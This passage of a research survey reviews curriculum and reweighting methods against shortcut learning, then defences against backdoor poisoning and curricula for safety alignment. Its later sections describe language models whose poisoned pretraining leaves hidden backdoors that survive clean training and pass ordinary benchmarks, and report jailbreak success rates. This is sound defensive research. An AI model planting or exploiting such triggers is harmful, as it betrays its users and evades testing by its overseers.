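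The same methods also preserve shortcuts learned in the first stage, so freezing is useful only to the extent that this stage is free of them. When the first of ten tasks contained the colour shortcut, the bias could persist through nine later tasks that lacked it, especially with methods that limited changes to the model.

Keeping the earlier layers fixed doesn't always prevent shortcut learning. In Park and colleagues' tests, the final classifier still learned the texture shortcut even though the earlier layers couldn't change. But in Tsoy and Konstantinov's networks, training the last layer on shortcut images did little harm when the earlier layers had learned from clean images, meaning ones without the shortcut.

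The difference probably lies in how the earlier layers had been trained. Tsoy and Konstantinov's clean images also contained the digits and backgrounds, but paired with the classes at random, so those layers could learn to discard them. Pretraining had not rewarded Park and colleagues' networks for discarding the added textures, which remained easy to read from their features. If so, a stage of line drawings or grey images would be a poor preparation for freezing, because it would teach the network about shape without teaching it to ignore texture or colour.

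This is an inference from two different set-ups, and Tsoy and Konstantinov trained the clean layers at the same time as the biased one, not before it. They also tried freezing all but one block of layers during training on shortcut data. How well this worked depended on the dataset and the type of network, so there is no general rule about which layers to freeze. Freezing can also lower accuracy, as it did in Starace and Soule's network, which reached 11.6%. Tsoy and Konstantinov's networks with clean features made more errors on data where the shortcut always worked.

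### Keeping exceptions in the fine stage

Lee and colleagues tested a repair applied after training. During a sequence of ten tasks with varying amounts of colour bias, they stored a small set of images balanced by class and colour, then retrained only the final layer on it. With 1,000 stored images, this retraining reduced the share of correct answers that changed with colour from 52.0% to 34.4% for a network trained by plain fine-tuning, and from 28.0% to 18.2% for one trained with a method that keeps its outputs close to those of its earlier version. Accuracy rose in both cases. On photographs of faces, the improvement was smaller and accuracy dropped slightly. The repair requires someone to know the shortcut and label the stored images for it.

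Ordinary replay also helped. With 2,000 stored images, 25.5% of correct answers changed with colour, about half the rate for plain fine-tuning. But accuracy also rose from 19.5% to 60.8%, so better overall retention of the earlier tasks may explain much of the improvement. Replaying blurred images similarly preserved networks' tolerance of blur.

Park and colleagues recommend controlling the shortcut's reliability throughout later training, but they didn't test replay or continued decorrelation after a clean first stage. Their other results allow a rough estimate of how much would be needed. Suppose a share r of the fine-stage images have random textures, and texture predicts the class perfectly in the rest. With ten classes, texture then matches the class in a fraction 1 − 0.9r of all images. Replaying random textures in 28% of the images would lower that match rate to 75%.

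Lowering the match rate from 100% to 75% would be a large improvement for a classifier on fixed features, whose conflict accuracy was 11.4% at a 100% match and 44.9% at 75%. It might achieve little for a whole network, since networks trained from scratch at a 75% match still chose the texture on 74.7% of conflict images. Lowering the match rate to 25% would require random textures in 83% of the images. A network that already recognised the objects well might need far fewer such images, but this would have to be demonstrated with a curriculum.

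The first stage also needs enough data. Pawlak found that training on just 1,000 images at first lowered final accuracy, even after 160 further passes through the full dataset, and a trainer may have only a small collection of images in which the shortcut is unreliable. Mixing that collection into the whole run would avoid a long first stage on it. It would also test something Park and colleagues did not, which is whether showing the random textures first works better than spreading the same number evenly through training.

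## Ordering training by data group

A curriculum over data groups can start with examples in which the shortcut is unreliable, much as Park and colleagues did with random textures, but these examples must come from the existing data. Most methods find them by dividing the data into groups.

### Groups that hide a shortcut

The groups are usually combinations of class and shortcut value, like the four groups in Waterbirds. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) writes each group as g = (a, y), where a is the shortcut's value and y is the class label.

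Coarser groups can hide the shortcut. In the Waterbirds training images, the background-only rule is right for 95% of landbirds and 95% of waterbirds. A trainer who groups the images only by class would therefore see no problem in either class, even though the rule's worst-group accuracy across the four class-background groups is zero.

Balancing the groups greatly improves worst-group accuracy even without a curriculum. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) compares networks trained on different subsets of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 44.7% with a random subset, 89.0% with a random subset balanced by group, 24.8% with the easiest images, and 31.9% with the hardest. A curriculum that starts with balanced groups therefore has to outperform plain balancing before any improvement can be attributed to its order.

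### Why imbalance favours the shortcut early

*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang et al., 2023) bases its curriculum on a simplified model of training. Each example has three patches in random order: one with the core feature at strength β_c, one with the shortcut at strength β_s, and one of noise. The shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction α of the examples. The network has one hidden layer, and each neuron cubes its input.

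Because of the cubing, a neuron's weight w on a feature grows in proportion to its own square:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + ηA · wₜ²

Here η is the learning rate. Ignoring constants, A is at most β_c³ for the core feature and at least β_s³(2α − 1) for the shortcut. This growth is faster than exponential, so a small early lead soon becomes a very large one. The shortcut wins if

β_c³ < β_s³(2α − 1).

At the 95% match rate in Waterbirds, the network favors the shortcut whenever the core feature is less than about 97% as strong as the shortcut. At a 60% match rate, it would be sure to favor the shortcut only if the core feature were less than 58% as strong. At 50%, examples that support the shortcut cancel those that contradict it, and the network doesn't learn the shortcut at all. The early push towards the shortcut in the XOR theorem similarly shrinks as the data becomes more balanced.

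Deng and colleagues prove that after this early period, the network predicts the value of the shortcut, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The theorem doesn't cover later training, when training on the exceptions might correct this.

### Starting balanced and expanding

Progressive data expansion begins with balanced groups and gradually adds the rest of the data. On Waterbirds, it works as follows:

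1. Draw 56 images from each group, which is the size of the smallest one. This gives 224 of the 4,795 training images.
2. Train on them for 140 passes.
3. Add ten images, spread as evenly as possible over the groups, and train for ten more passes. Repeat this step.
4. Keep the version of the network with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images.

Deng and colleagues mainly compared it with GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds. GroupDRO multiplies each group's loss by a weight. After each step, it multiplies that weight by exp(η · loss) and rescales all the weights to sum to one. Training therefore concentrates on whichever group the network currently handles worst.

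The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the shortcut is the mention of demographic groups.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.0% (97.1%) | 45.0% (94.8%) | 58.2% (92.2%) |
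| Balanced subset only | 86.9% (89.2%) | 86.1% (91.3%) | 64.7% (83.7%) |
| GroupDRO | 86.7% (93.2%) | 86.3% (92.9%) | 69.4% (89.6%) |
| Progressive data expansion | 90.3% (92.4%) | 91.0% (92.0%) | 71.5% (86.3%) |

Progressive data expansion had the best worst-group accuracy of these four methods on every dataset. On Waterbirds, it reached its best result after the equivalent of about nine passes through the full dataset, compared with 92 for GroupDRO. But training on the balanced subset alone accounts for most of its gain on the photograph datasets (17 of the 20 points on Waterbirds and 41 of the 46 on CelebA). On CivilComments, the same training accounts for about half the gain.

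The expansion stage was also much shorter than the method's name suggests. The best Waterbirds network emerged after training equivalent to 8.9 passes through the full dataset, and the 140 passes through the 224 starting images accounted for 6.5 of these. Under Deng and colleagues' schedule, the remaining training allowed for about five expansions, or 50 extra images. The background would then have matched the bird in fewer than 60% of the training images, compared with 95% in the full dataset. The best network therefore never had to keep its core features while training on data with the original shortcut, so its score provides little evidence about the third link in the coarse-to-fine hypothesis.

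Even the smaller gain from the expansion stage may be due to a lower learning rate, which Deng and colleagues cut from 0.01 to 0.0001 when the stage began. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 86.0% before the expansion to 90.3% after it, but when they left the rate unchanged, it was 85.4% after the expansion. Training longer on the balanced images at the lower rate would show how much the added images contributed.

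The third link was tested on artificial data in which the shortcut was right 98% of the time. Standard training gave a worst-group accuracy of zero. Starting with balanced data and then adding all the remaining examples at once raised it to 74.2%, while adding them gradually raised it to 93.0%. The artificial core feature was easy to learn during the balanced stage, which may explain why the benefit lasted longer than it did for Park and colleagues' networks.

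Deng and colleagues attribute the lasting benefit to momentum, a running average of past updates that many training methods use. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell quickly when they reset the optimiser after the balanced stage. On the artificial data, however, a reset lowered the score for gradual expansion by only half a point. Momentum also fades fast, and with the setting they used on the artificial data, an update's influence falls below 1% after 44 steps. Momentum may ease the transition to new data, but what the network learned has to be preserved in its weights for the rest of training.

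### Exceptions before easy examples

A curriculum that starts with easy examples would do nearly the opposite of progressive data expansion. In *Curriculum-enhanced GroupDRO*, Barbalau (2024) expects it to build the shortcut into the network's weights, because the shortcut usually works on the easiest examples. Several methods for finding shortcuts already rely on this pattern. One repeatedly discards the highest-loss examples until only shortcut examples remain, a procedure that Barbalau notes closely resembles self-paced learning.

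Barbalau's curriculum first splits the data into examples that agree with the shortcut and exceptions to it. A network trained for one pass then ranks the examples by loss. The main network starts with the easiest fifth of the exceptions and an equal number of the hardest agreeing examples. On Waterbirds, that would be 48 images of each kind. Each later stage adds another fifth of the exceptions and as many agreeing examples. After the fifth stage, the network trains on the whole dataset but still draws equally from both kinds. GroupDRO adjusts the group weights throughout.

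| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.1% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| GroupDRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| GroupDRO, easy examples first | 49.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Barbalau's curriculum | 84.8% | 89.8% | 73.5% |
| Same, but easiest agreeing examples first | 84.3% | 89.4% | 71.4% |

The fall in worst-group accuracy from 78.6% to 49.4% on Waterbirds is better evidence for Barbalau's warning about easy-first training than the zeros on CelebA and CivilComments. In the runs that scored zero, the networks may have failed to learn the task rather than relied on a shortcut. Their average accuracy was 86.7% on CelebA and 82.0% on CivilComments, with no variation between runs, as one would expect if the networks had given every example the same label.

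The benefit of Barbalau's order is also uncertain. The final stage draws exceptions and agreeing examples equally often, so better balance could explain part of the gain over GroupDRO. Starting with the easiest agreeing examples instead of the hardest changed the results on the photographs by half a point or less. The 6.2-point gain on Waterbirds is also relative to a weak baseline. Deng and colleagues measured 86.7% for GroupDRO on the same dataset, higher than the 84.8% for Barbalau's full method.

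### Shortcut examples first in language models

In *Curriculum Debiasing*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) got good results by starting with shortcut examples. They studied parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adapts a language model by training a small share of its parameters, typically 1% or less. They found that models tuned this way learn shortcut examples as fast as fully fine-tuned models but learn the exceptions much more slowly.

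For instance, a model might have to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, it usually does if the two share most of their words. A model that relies on this overlap will wrongly conclude that "the doctor paid the actor" follows from "the actor paid the doctor".

Lee and colleagues use a very small language model to find the shortcut examples, much as Dagaev and colleagues did with images. If the small model gives an example's correct label the probability p, the main model draws that example with probability

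P = α · p^S, where S = β − 2t/T.

Here t is the current stage, T is the number of stages, α sets the overall sampling rate, and β sets how long sampling favors shortcut examples. With β = 1, S falls from 1 to −1. Suppose p is 0.9 for an easy example and 0.3 for a hard one. The main model is three times as likely to draw the easy example at the start, equally likely to draw either halfway through, and three times as likely to draw the hard one at the end.

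The next table shows accuracy on challenge tests where the shortcut fails, before and after Lee and colleagues added the curriculum. The models are versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. Adapter and LoRA are two common methods for tuning only a small number of parameters.

| Tuning method | Inference | Fact checking | Recognising paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 52.5% → 64.1% | 56.8% → 63.8% | 34.5% → 39.7% |
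| LoRA | 51.0% → 58.2% | 56.4% → 63.7% | 34.1% → 41.5% |

Accuracy on ordinary test data also rose in all six cases, by 0.7 to 2.8 points. The curriculum raised challenge scores by 2 to 5 points for Llama-3.2-1B, a model about nine times as large. Much of the gain with BERT came from making up for a weakness of tuning only a few parameters, since full fine-tuning without the curriculum already scored 62.5% on inference and 63.2% on fact checking. Some methods that only reweight examples scored higher on the paraphrase challenge, up to 50.9%, but lost 3 to 10 points of accuracy on ordinary paraphrases.

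When Lee and colleagues reversed the order for Llama with LoRA, accuracy on the inference challenge was 59.8%, compared with 65.1% for the curriculum and 61.3% without one. The reversed run ended on shortcut examples, which may explain its low score. The formula also draws hard examples somewhat more often over the whole run, so the curriculum changes the mix of examples as well as their order.

BERT with an Adapter scored 65.8% on the inference challenge when the shortcut-heavy phase took up half of training (β = 1). Lengthening that phase to 70% of training (β = 1.4) lowered the score to 50.1%, which eliminated the gain.

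Lee and colleagues' curriculum starts the opposite way from the other two, but all three limit the shortcut's influence late in training. Deng and colleagues' best Waterbirds network stopped training while its data were still nearly balanced, Barbalau draws equal numbers of examples that fit the shortcut and exceptions to it until the end, and Lee and colleagues finish by favouring exceptions. The curriculum that Rubruck and colleagues tested on people and small networks also began with the simple rule and ended with many exceptions. The mix of examples at the end of training may therefore matter more than which examples come first.

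### How finely to divide the data

Splitting each class into two groups treats every exception alike, although some examples contain several misleading cues and others only one. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) ranks all the examples in a class by how strongly shortcuts appear in them. In one of its illustrations, most cows stand on grass in daylight and most camels in the desert at night. A network first learns to use the background. If the examples it has learned are then removed, it learns to use the lighting, and only after that the animals.

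Sebra automates this process. When the network's probability for an example's correct label exceeds a threshold, the algorithm records the current pass as that example's rank and drops the example from training. It gives more weight to the easier of the remaining examples, so that the network finishes learning one cue before it starts on the next.

Kappiyath and colleagues tested Sebra's ranking on UrbanCars, a dataset of car pictures with two known shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. They measured agreement with the true order using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Sebra's ranking scored 0.85, compared with 0.40 for an earlier method that needed human help and 0.12 for ranking the examples by when an ordinary network learned them. Dropping the learned examples accounted for most of the improvement, raising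 the score to 0.79 without the extra weights.

A second network then trains on all the data with a contrastive loss. Within each class, the loss pulls an example's internal representation towards those of examples with weaker shortcuts and pushes it away from those of examples with equally strong ones. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 33.2% with standard training to 73.8%, close to the 75.7% that GroupDRO reached with labels for both shortcuts. Ordinary accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. This comparison changes the loss as well as the grouping, so it doesn't show how much the finer ranking contributed.

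Examples can be difficult for reasons other than weak shortcuts. Kappiyath and colleagues found that mislabelled images got the highest ranks, as if they had the weakest shortcuts. This ranking helps find labelling errors, but it could also give extra influence to mislabelled examples that an attacker planted.

*Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) compares coarse and fine descriptions more directly. An earlier method, CCDB, summarised the features of each class as a single bell-shaped distribution and weighted the examples to make the distributions match. Zhao and Zhang replace these distributions with a grid that has one cell for each combination of true class and the class that a deliberately biased network predicts, so ten classes give 100 cells.

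To make the network biased, they train it on a random 10% of the data, select the half of each class that it classifies most confidently, and train a new network on those examples. They repeat the last two steps, usually three times in all. Each round removes more exceptions to the shortcut, so the predictions follow it more closely. Their success also supports Barbalau's concern, because repeatedly training on the easiest examples reliably produces a biased network.

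Let P be the share of a class that falls in a cell, q the share of the whole dataset with the same biased prediction, and M the number of examples in the cell. The weight of each example is then

w = q / (P · M).

This is much more aggressive than balancing the groups. The table below applies the formula to Waterbirds, assuming the biased network predicts the background perfectly.

| Group | Share of dataset | Share drawn with equal groups | Share drawn with these weights |
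|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 25% | 4% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 25% | 25% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 25% | 70% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 25% | 1% |

With these weights, the background matches the bird in only 5% of the images the network sees, so the shortcut is as strong as before but reversed. Zhao and Zhang defend strong weighting by arguing that large groups are more varied than small ones, so equal numbers aren't enough. Strong weighting worked on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with the inferred cells and 91.8% with the true groups.

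The finer division added almost nothing to CCDB's 90.5% on Waterbirds. It helped more on CelebA (85.3% to 89.2%) and CivilComments (75.0% to 78.5%). On a coloured-digit dataset where 0.5% of the training examples were exceptions, accuracy on unbiased test data rose from 83.2% to 89.0%. Weighting exceptions more heavily could explain part of these gains. Zhao and Zhang also warn that their method for finding cells may work less well on datasets like CelebA, which has only one small group, because the biased network follows the shortcut less closely there.

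### Changing the order or only the weights

Only some of these methods are curricula. GroupDRO and fine-grained balancing change how much each example counts but have no planned order. Sebra uses an order to rank the examples, then trains its final network without one. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) proposes combining reweighting with a planned order. After each phase of training, it raises the share of the groups that are hardest for the model, using much the same formula as GroupDRO. With two equally common groups, η = 1 and difficulty scores one point apart, the harder group's share would rise from 50% to 73%.

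| Method | Main training has a planned order | Needs labels for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive data expansion | Yes | Yes |
| Barbalau's curriculum | Yes | Yes |
| Curriculum Debiasing | Yes | No |
| GroupDRO | No | Yes |
| Sebra | No | Only for a small validation set |
| Fine-grained balancing | No | No |

The three methods with a planned order also change how often the model sees each kind of example. None of them has a shuffled-order control, so their gains can't establish that order helps. Fine-grained balancing, which uses no planned order or shortcut labels, did about as well as progressive data expansion on Waterbirds. This suggests that the mix of examples can account for most of the improvement.

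### When there is more than one shortcut

Suppressing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. In the training images, the background and the object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the car's class 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of these images, and neither matches in 0.25%.

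The table shows each network's ordinary accuracy and how many points it lost when one or both cues were misleading. The figures for Sebra and fine-grained balancing come from their own papers.

| Training method | Shortcut labels in training | Ordinary accuracy | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
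| GroupDRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Balanced subset | Both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Sebra | None | 92.5% | 6.5 | 7.8 | 17.3 |
| Fine-grained balancing | None | 93.0% | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.9 |

When GroupDRO had labels only for the background, the loss from a misleading object more than doubled. The groups were too coarse to reveal this second shortcut. For example, city cars on country backgrounds formed a single group, and 95% of them still had a city object beside them, so the object was the easiest cue left once the background became less useful.

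Methods that infer the shortcut from an early network can have the same problem, because networks learn different shortcuts at different times. Li and colleagues' standard network relied mostly on the background after one pass through the data, and about equally on the background and the object after two. One method identifies exceptions as the examples that an early network gets wrong. With a network trained for one pass, it reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object, and with a network trained for two, it did the reverse.

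Sebra and fine-grained balancing reduced reliance on both shortcuts in UrbanCars. Sebra was less successful on a version of CelebA where the task is to recognise smiles and the shortcuts are gender and age. The loss from a misleading gender cue fell from 22.7 points to 2.2, but the loss from a misleading age cue rose from 2.0 to 6.9. When both cues were misleading, the loss still fell from 43.8 points to 20.4.

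Li and colleagues' own solution trains several final layers on the same features, each using images altered to disrupt one shortcut, and combines their predictions. On UrbanCars, its ordinary accuracy was 96.7%, and it lost only 2.1 points with a misleading background, 2.7 with a misleading object and 5.9 with both. The method doesn't need a shortcut label for each image, but it does require knowing what the shortcuts are.

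Neither Deng and colleagues nor Barbalau tested their curricula on UrbanCars. Starting with balanced data becomes harder with more shortcuts, because the smallest group shrinks quickly. UrbanCars has 4,000 training images per class, and both cues are misleading in about ten of them. A balanced set would therefore contain about 80 of the 8,000 images, which helps explain why training only on the balanced subset gave an ordinary accuracy of just 71.1%. With a third independent shortcut of the same strength, the smallest group would average half an image per class.

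## Training order against poisoned data and jailbreaks

Balancing the data works against a natural shortcut because the shortcut has exceptions. Some images show landbirds on water, for example, and a trainer can use those more often. An attacker who plants a trigger chooses which training images carry it and usually makes sure they all have the same label, so the trainer has no counterexamples to use.

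### How a trigger resembles a shortcut

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats a trigger as a spurious correlation that an attacker creates. For example, the sticker that makes a model label any cow a "horse" predicts "horse" perfectly in training and looks much the same in every image, while real horses vary in appearance.

*Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) based a defence on the resemblance between backdoor triggers and shortcuts, but the survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) found only a few studies that take this approach. Ordinary shortcuts can also behave like triggers. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes "natural backdoors" in models that read computer code. The models learn from clean but biased data to rely too heavily on certain tokens, which can then cause errors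 even though nobody planted them.

A trigger differs from a Waterbirds background in a way that matters for training order. Every Waterbirds photograph has a background, so a network can use it instead of the bird. But a trigger appears in only a small share of the images, so the network learns both the trigger and the core features it needs to classify the rest.

Good core features may not make a network less likely to learn the trigger. If an attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a dog and labels it "horse", a network that recognises dogs gets the label wrong, and learning the trigger is an easy way to correct the error. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of real horses and leaves the labels alone. If the network already recognises horses, learning the trigger reduces its error less. Learning core features first might therefore help more against clean-label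 attacks, but this inference is untested.

### When the easy examples are poisoned

Networks learn most triggers very early, as they do other simple cues. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. The loss on poisoned images fell much faster for all nine attacks, and for six of them it was almost zero after two passes through the data.

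An easy-first schedule could therefore concentrate poisoned images early in training. Suppose it ranks the 50,000 training images by the loss of a network trained briefly on the same data, and starts with the easiest 10,000. If all 5,000 poisoned images are among them, they make up half of the first stage. This is a worst case, because some poisoned images keep a high loss.

The danger depends on which network ranks the training examples by difficulty. A network trained only on clean data would find a dog labelled "horse" very hard, so the schedule would leave that image until late. Curriculum Debiasing starts with easy examples but avoids strengthening natural shortcuts by finishing on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong label. It can't do this when every example with the trigger has the attacker's label.

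### Finding poison by its low loss

Anti-Backdoor Learning turns the early drop in loss into a defence:

1. For the first 20 of 100 passes, replace each example's loss ℓ with sign(ℓ − 0.5) · ℓ. Training lowers the loss as usual while it is above 0.5 and pushes it back up when it falls below. This holds clean examples near 0.5, while poisoned ones tend to drop well below it.
2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as suspected poison. In CIFAR-10, that is 500 images.
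3. For the remaining passes, train normally on the other 99% and raise the loss on the suspects, so that the network unlearns the link between trigger and label.

Most of the poisoned images stay in the training set. If all 500 suspects are poisoned, another 4,500 poisoned images remain among the 49,500 that the network still learns from. But the third step subtracts the average loss on the suspects from the average loss on the rest, and the remaining poisoned images make up only one eleventh of the rest. The suspects therefore carry about eleven times as much weight as the remaining poisoned images. If 70% of the data were poisoned, the suspects would carry only 1.4 times as much. When Li and colleagues tested that poisoning rate, two of the four attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

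At 10% poisoning, the defence cut the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.7% to 7.7%. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 83.6% to 84.8%. The hardest attack still succeeded 29.8% of the time. Li and colleagues also found the defence less effective against triggers blended into the whole picture, perhaps because ordinary photographs contain similar patterns.

Simply deleting low-loss images early in training doesn't work well, because some poisoned images escape the filter and several attacks need very few to work. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because many clean images also have a low loss after about 20 passes.

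The defence may reduce accuracy when the training data contains no poison. Li and colleagues reported a drop of less than one percentage point on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, but a later comparison in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a drop from 91.2% to 70.4%. The method always treats some images as poisoned, even when the dataset is clean. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists successors that separate clean and poisoned data more gradually, partly to reduce false alarms.

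### A branch that traps the trigger

A defender can also let a small network learn the trigger and then discard that network. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) did this for language models, using the first few layers as a deliberately weak model to learn the trigger. Dagaev and colleagues similarly used a small network to identify images with shortcuts.

Zhu and colleagues developed a version for image networks trained from scratch:

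1. Add a small side branch that runs from the image straight to the final classifier. For a ResNet-18, it has three convolutional blocks.
2. Train both branches together for one pass with the ordinary loss. The side branch picks up the trigger faster, and the main branch is better at recognising objects.
3. For the other 199 passes, combine the two predictions, giving more weight to the branch that is less certain. If E is the entropy of a branch's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, the main branch gets the weight E_main / (E_main + E_side). The main branch can then still learn easy clean images that the side branch learned first.
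4. During the same passes, add four losses that separate the branches. Two of them push the branches' features and predictions apart. Another keeps the side branch close to what it learned in the previous pass, and the last pushes each branch away from what the other learned then.
5. Delete the side branch.

With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the defence reduced the success rate of ten attacks to around 1% or less. Average accuracy on clean images was 89.4%, compared with 89.8% without the defence. On unpoisoned data, the defence lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

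Across five attacks, the average attack success rate was 90.8% without the separating losses and 0.5% with all four. The side branch's head start was therefore not enough, because the main branch later learned the trigger too. Two attacks with subtle or varying triggers succeeded at least 65% of the time when any one of the four losses was missing. Early learning can help a defender locate the trigger, but the defender must also keep the main network from learning it later.

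### Poison early, clean data later

Training on clean data after poisoned data sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), attacks on language models during fine-tuning succeeded most often when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training. Further training on enough clean data brought the success rate close to zero. The results for poison placed only at the start are less clear. The paper calls it mostly ineffective but also describes a case in which a small amount worked at the start but not at the end.

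Backdoors planted during pretraining can last longer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of language models' pretraining data, then trained the models in three more stages on clean data. One of the two kinds of poison produced a backdoor that survived all three stages in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The other kind produced a much weaker backdoor. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoors, because the models almost never misbehaved without the trigger. Their benchmark scores also looked normal. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

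Slowing a model's learning of a backdoor trigger may only delay the attack. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) studied small language models that learn from a teacher model, with 1% to 10% of the data poisoned. Limiting the size of the training signal kept the attack's success rate low for longer in several settings, but in others the benefit shrank as training continued. Similarly, Park and colleagues found that starting training with random textures delayed the shortcut without preventing it.

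### What a coarse stage could change

No study appears to have directly tested a coarse-to-fine curriculum against poisoned data, but the evidence on triggers gives some idea of what such a test might find.

Merging labels can't break the link between a trigger and its label. Suppose the target class is "horse" and the poisoned images come equally from the other nine CIFAR-10 classes, five of which are animals and four vehicles. If the coarse stage merges the classes into animals and vehicles, five ninths of the poisoned images have a correct label. But the trigger still predicts "animal" every time, and the poisoned vehicles still have the wrong label. The network might learn the trigger more slowly because fewer poisoned images are mislabeled, but in the fine stage they are all mislabeled again.

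Blurring the images could erase a trigger made of fine detail, but a large coloured patch would stay visible. Both kinds of trigger would be present in the sharp images used later. Networks learned six of Li and colleagues' nine attacks in about two passes through the data, so a fine stage of ordinary length would give them ample time to learn the trigger.

Training first on data from a trusted source looks more promising, mainly as a way to screen the rest of the data. A model trained on that source could flag later examples, such as the dog labelled "horse", if it assigns their labels a very low probability. It would miss clean-label attacks and wrongly flag unusual but legitimate examples.

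### Marking data by source

Language-model developers sometimes label their training data by source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), each document begins with the web address of its site, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses documents without these labels, because models trained only on labeled documents do worse when the labels are missing.

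The method resembles a coarse-to-fine curriculum because broad information about the data comes first. But the model sees the full text from the beginning, so the first stage adds a hint without simplifying the task.

The main argument for marking training data is efficiency. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes a large language model, put the content type, language, domain and source before each training example. It explains that this makes the next word easier to predict and can speed up learning. But marking doesn't always help. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested it on artificial languages and found that models trained with marks were worse than models trained without them at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, but did about as well with longer prompts.

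None of these findings shows that a model learns to discount bad sources. In principle, a source mark could help the model associate a planted pattern with an unreliable site instead of with language in general. But once the marks are gone, the model has to infer the source from the text, and the trigger is a strong clue to the source. The trigger might then bring back the behaviour that the model had associated with that site. Researchers could test this by poisoning one marked source, removing the marks in the final stage of training and measuring how often the trigger still works.

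### Safety training from easy to hard

Two studies from 2026 give more direct evidence about training order and language model safety. One orders its data by difficulty and the other by task, so neither uses a coarse-to-fine curriculum.

The first concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested an easy-to-hard curriculum called Staged-Competence. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. DPO makes the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one, and measures the change against a reference copy of the model.

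1. Before safety training, the model answers each request itself. The score m = cos(own, safe) − cos(own, unsafe) compares the meaning of its answer with the two in the pair. A high score marks an easy pair.
2. The trainer sorts the pairs from easy to hard and splits them into three equal groups, one for each stage.
3. Each stage starts with the easiest pairs in its group and gradually admits harder ones. After a fraction u of the stage, training draws from the easiest √u of the group, so half the group is available after a quarter of the stage.
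4. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference copy.

Kumar and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5 with 8 to 9 billion parameters, whose safety training others had removed. They first had to clean their two source datasets. In one, 82% of the "preferred" answers were unsafe, and in the other, 87% of the "rejected" answers were safe. They kept 10,931 of 92,840 pairs.

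The table averages their results over the three models. The harmful responses come from three sets of requests that differ from the training data, and the jailbreak column covers the two attacks that Kumar and colleagues tested against every method.

| Training method | New reference after each stage | Harmful responses | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, random order | No | 23.5% | 34.6% |
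| Fixed easy-to-hard order | No | 19.3% | 29.9% |
| Growing pool of pairs | No | 13.9% | 23.9% |
| Three stages, random order within each | Yes | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| Staged-Competence | Yes | 9.9% | 15.7% |

Staged-Competence lowered harmful responses by 13.6 percentage points. Across all five jailbreak attacks, the success rate fell from 37.4% to 20.9%, a drop of 16.5 points. The first version of the paper gave these reductions as 16% and 20%. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by one to three points, and the models still rarely refused harmless requests.

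The fixed easy-to-hard order comes closest to testing order alone, and it accounts for 4.2 of the 13.6 points. The growing pool changes how often the model sees each pair as well as when. If d is a pair's rank from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), the formula implies that training draws it about 2(1 − d) times as often as the average pair. The easiest pairs in a group appear about twice as often as average, and the hardest almost never appear. Rarely showing the model the hardest pairs, which may include the noisiest, could explain part of the gain. Kumar and colleagues did not run a shuffled-order control with the same frequencies or a hard-to-easy order.

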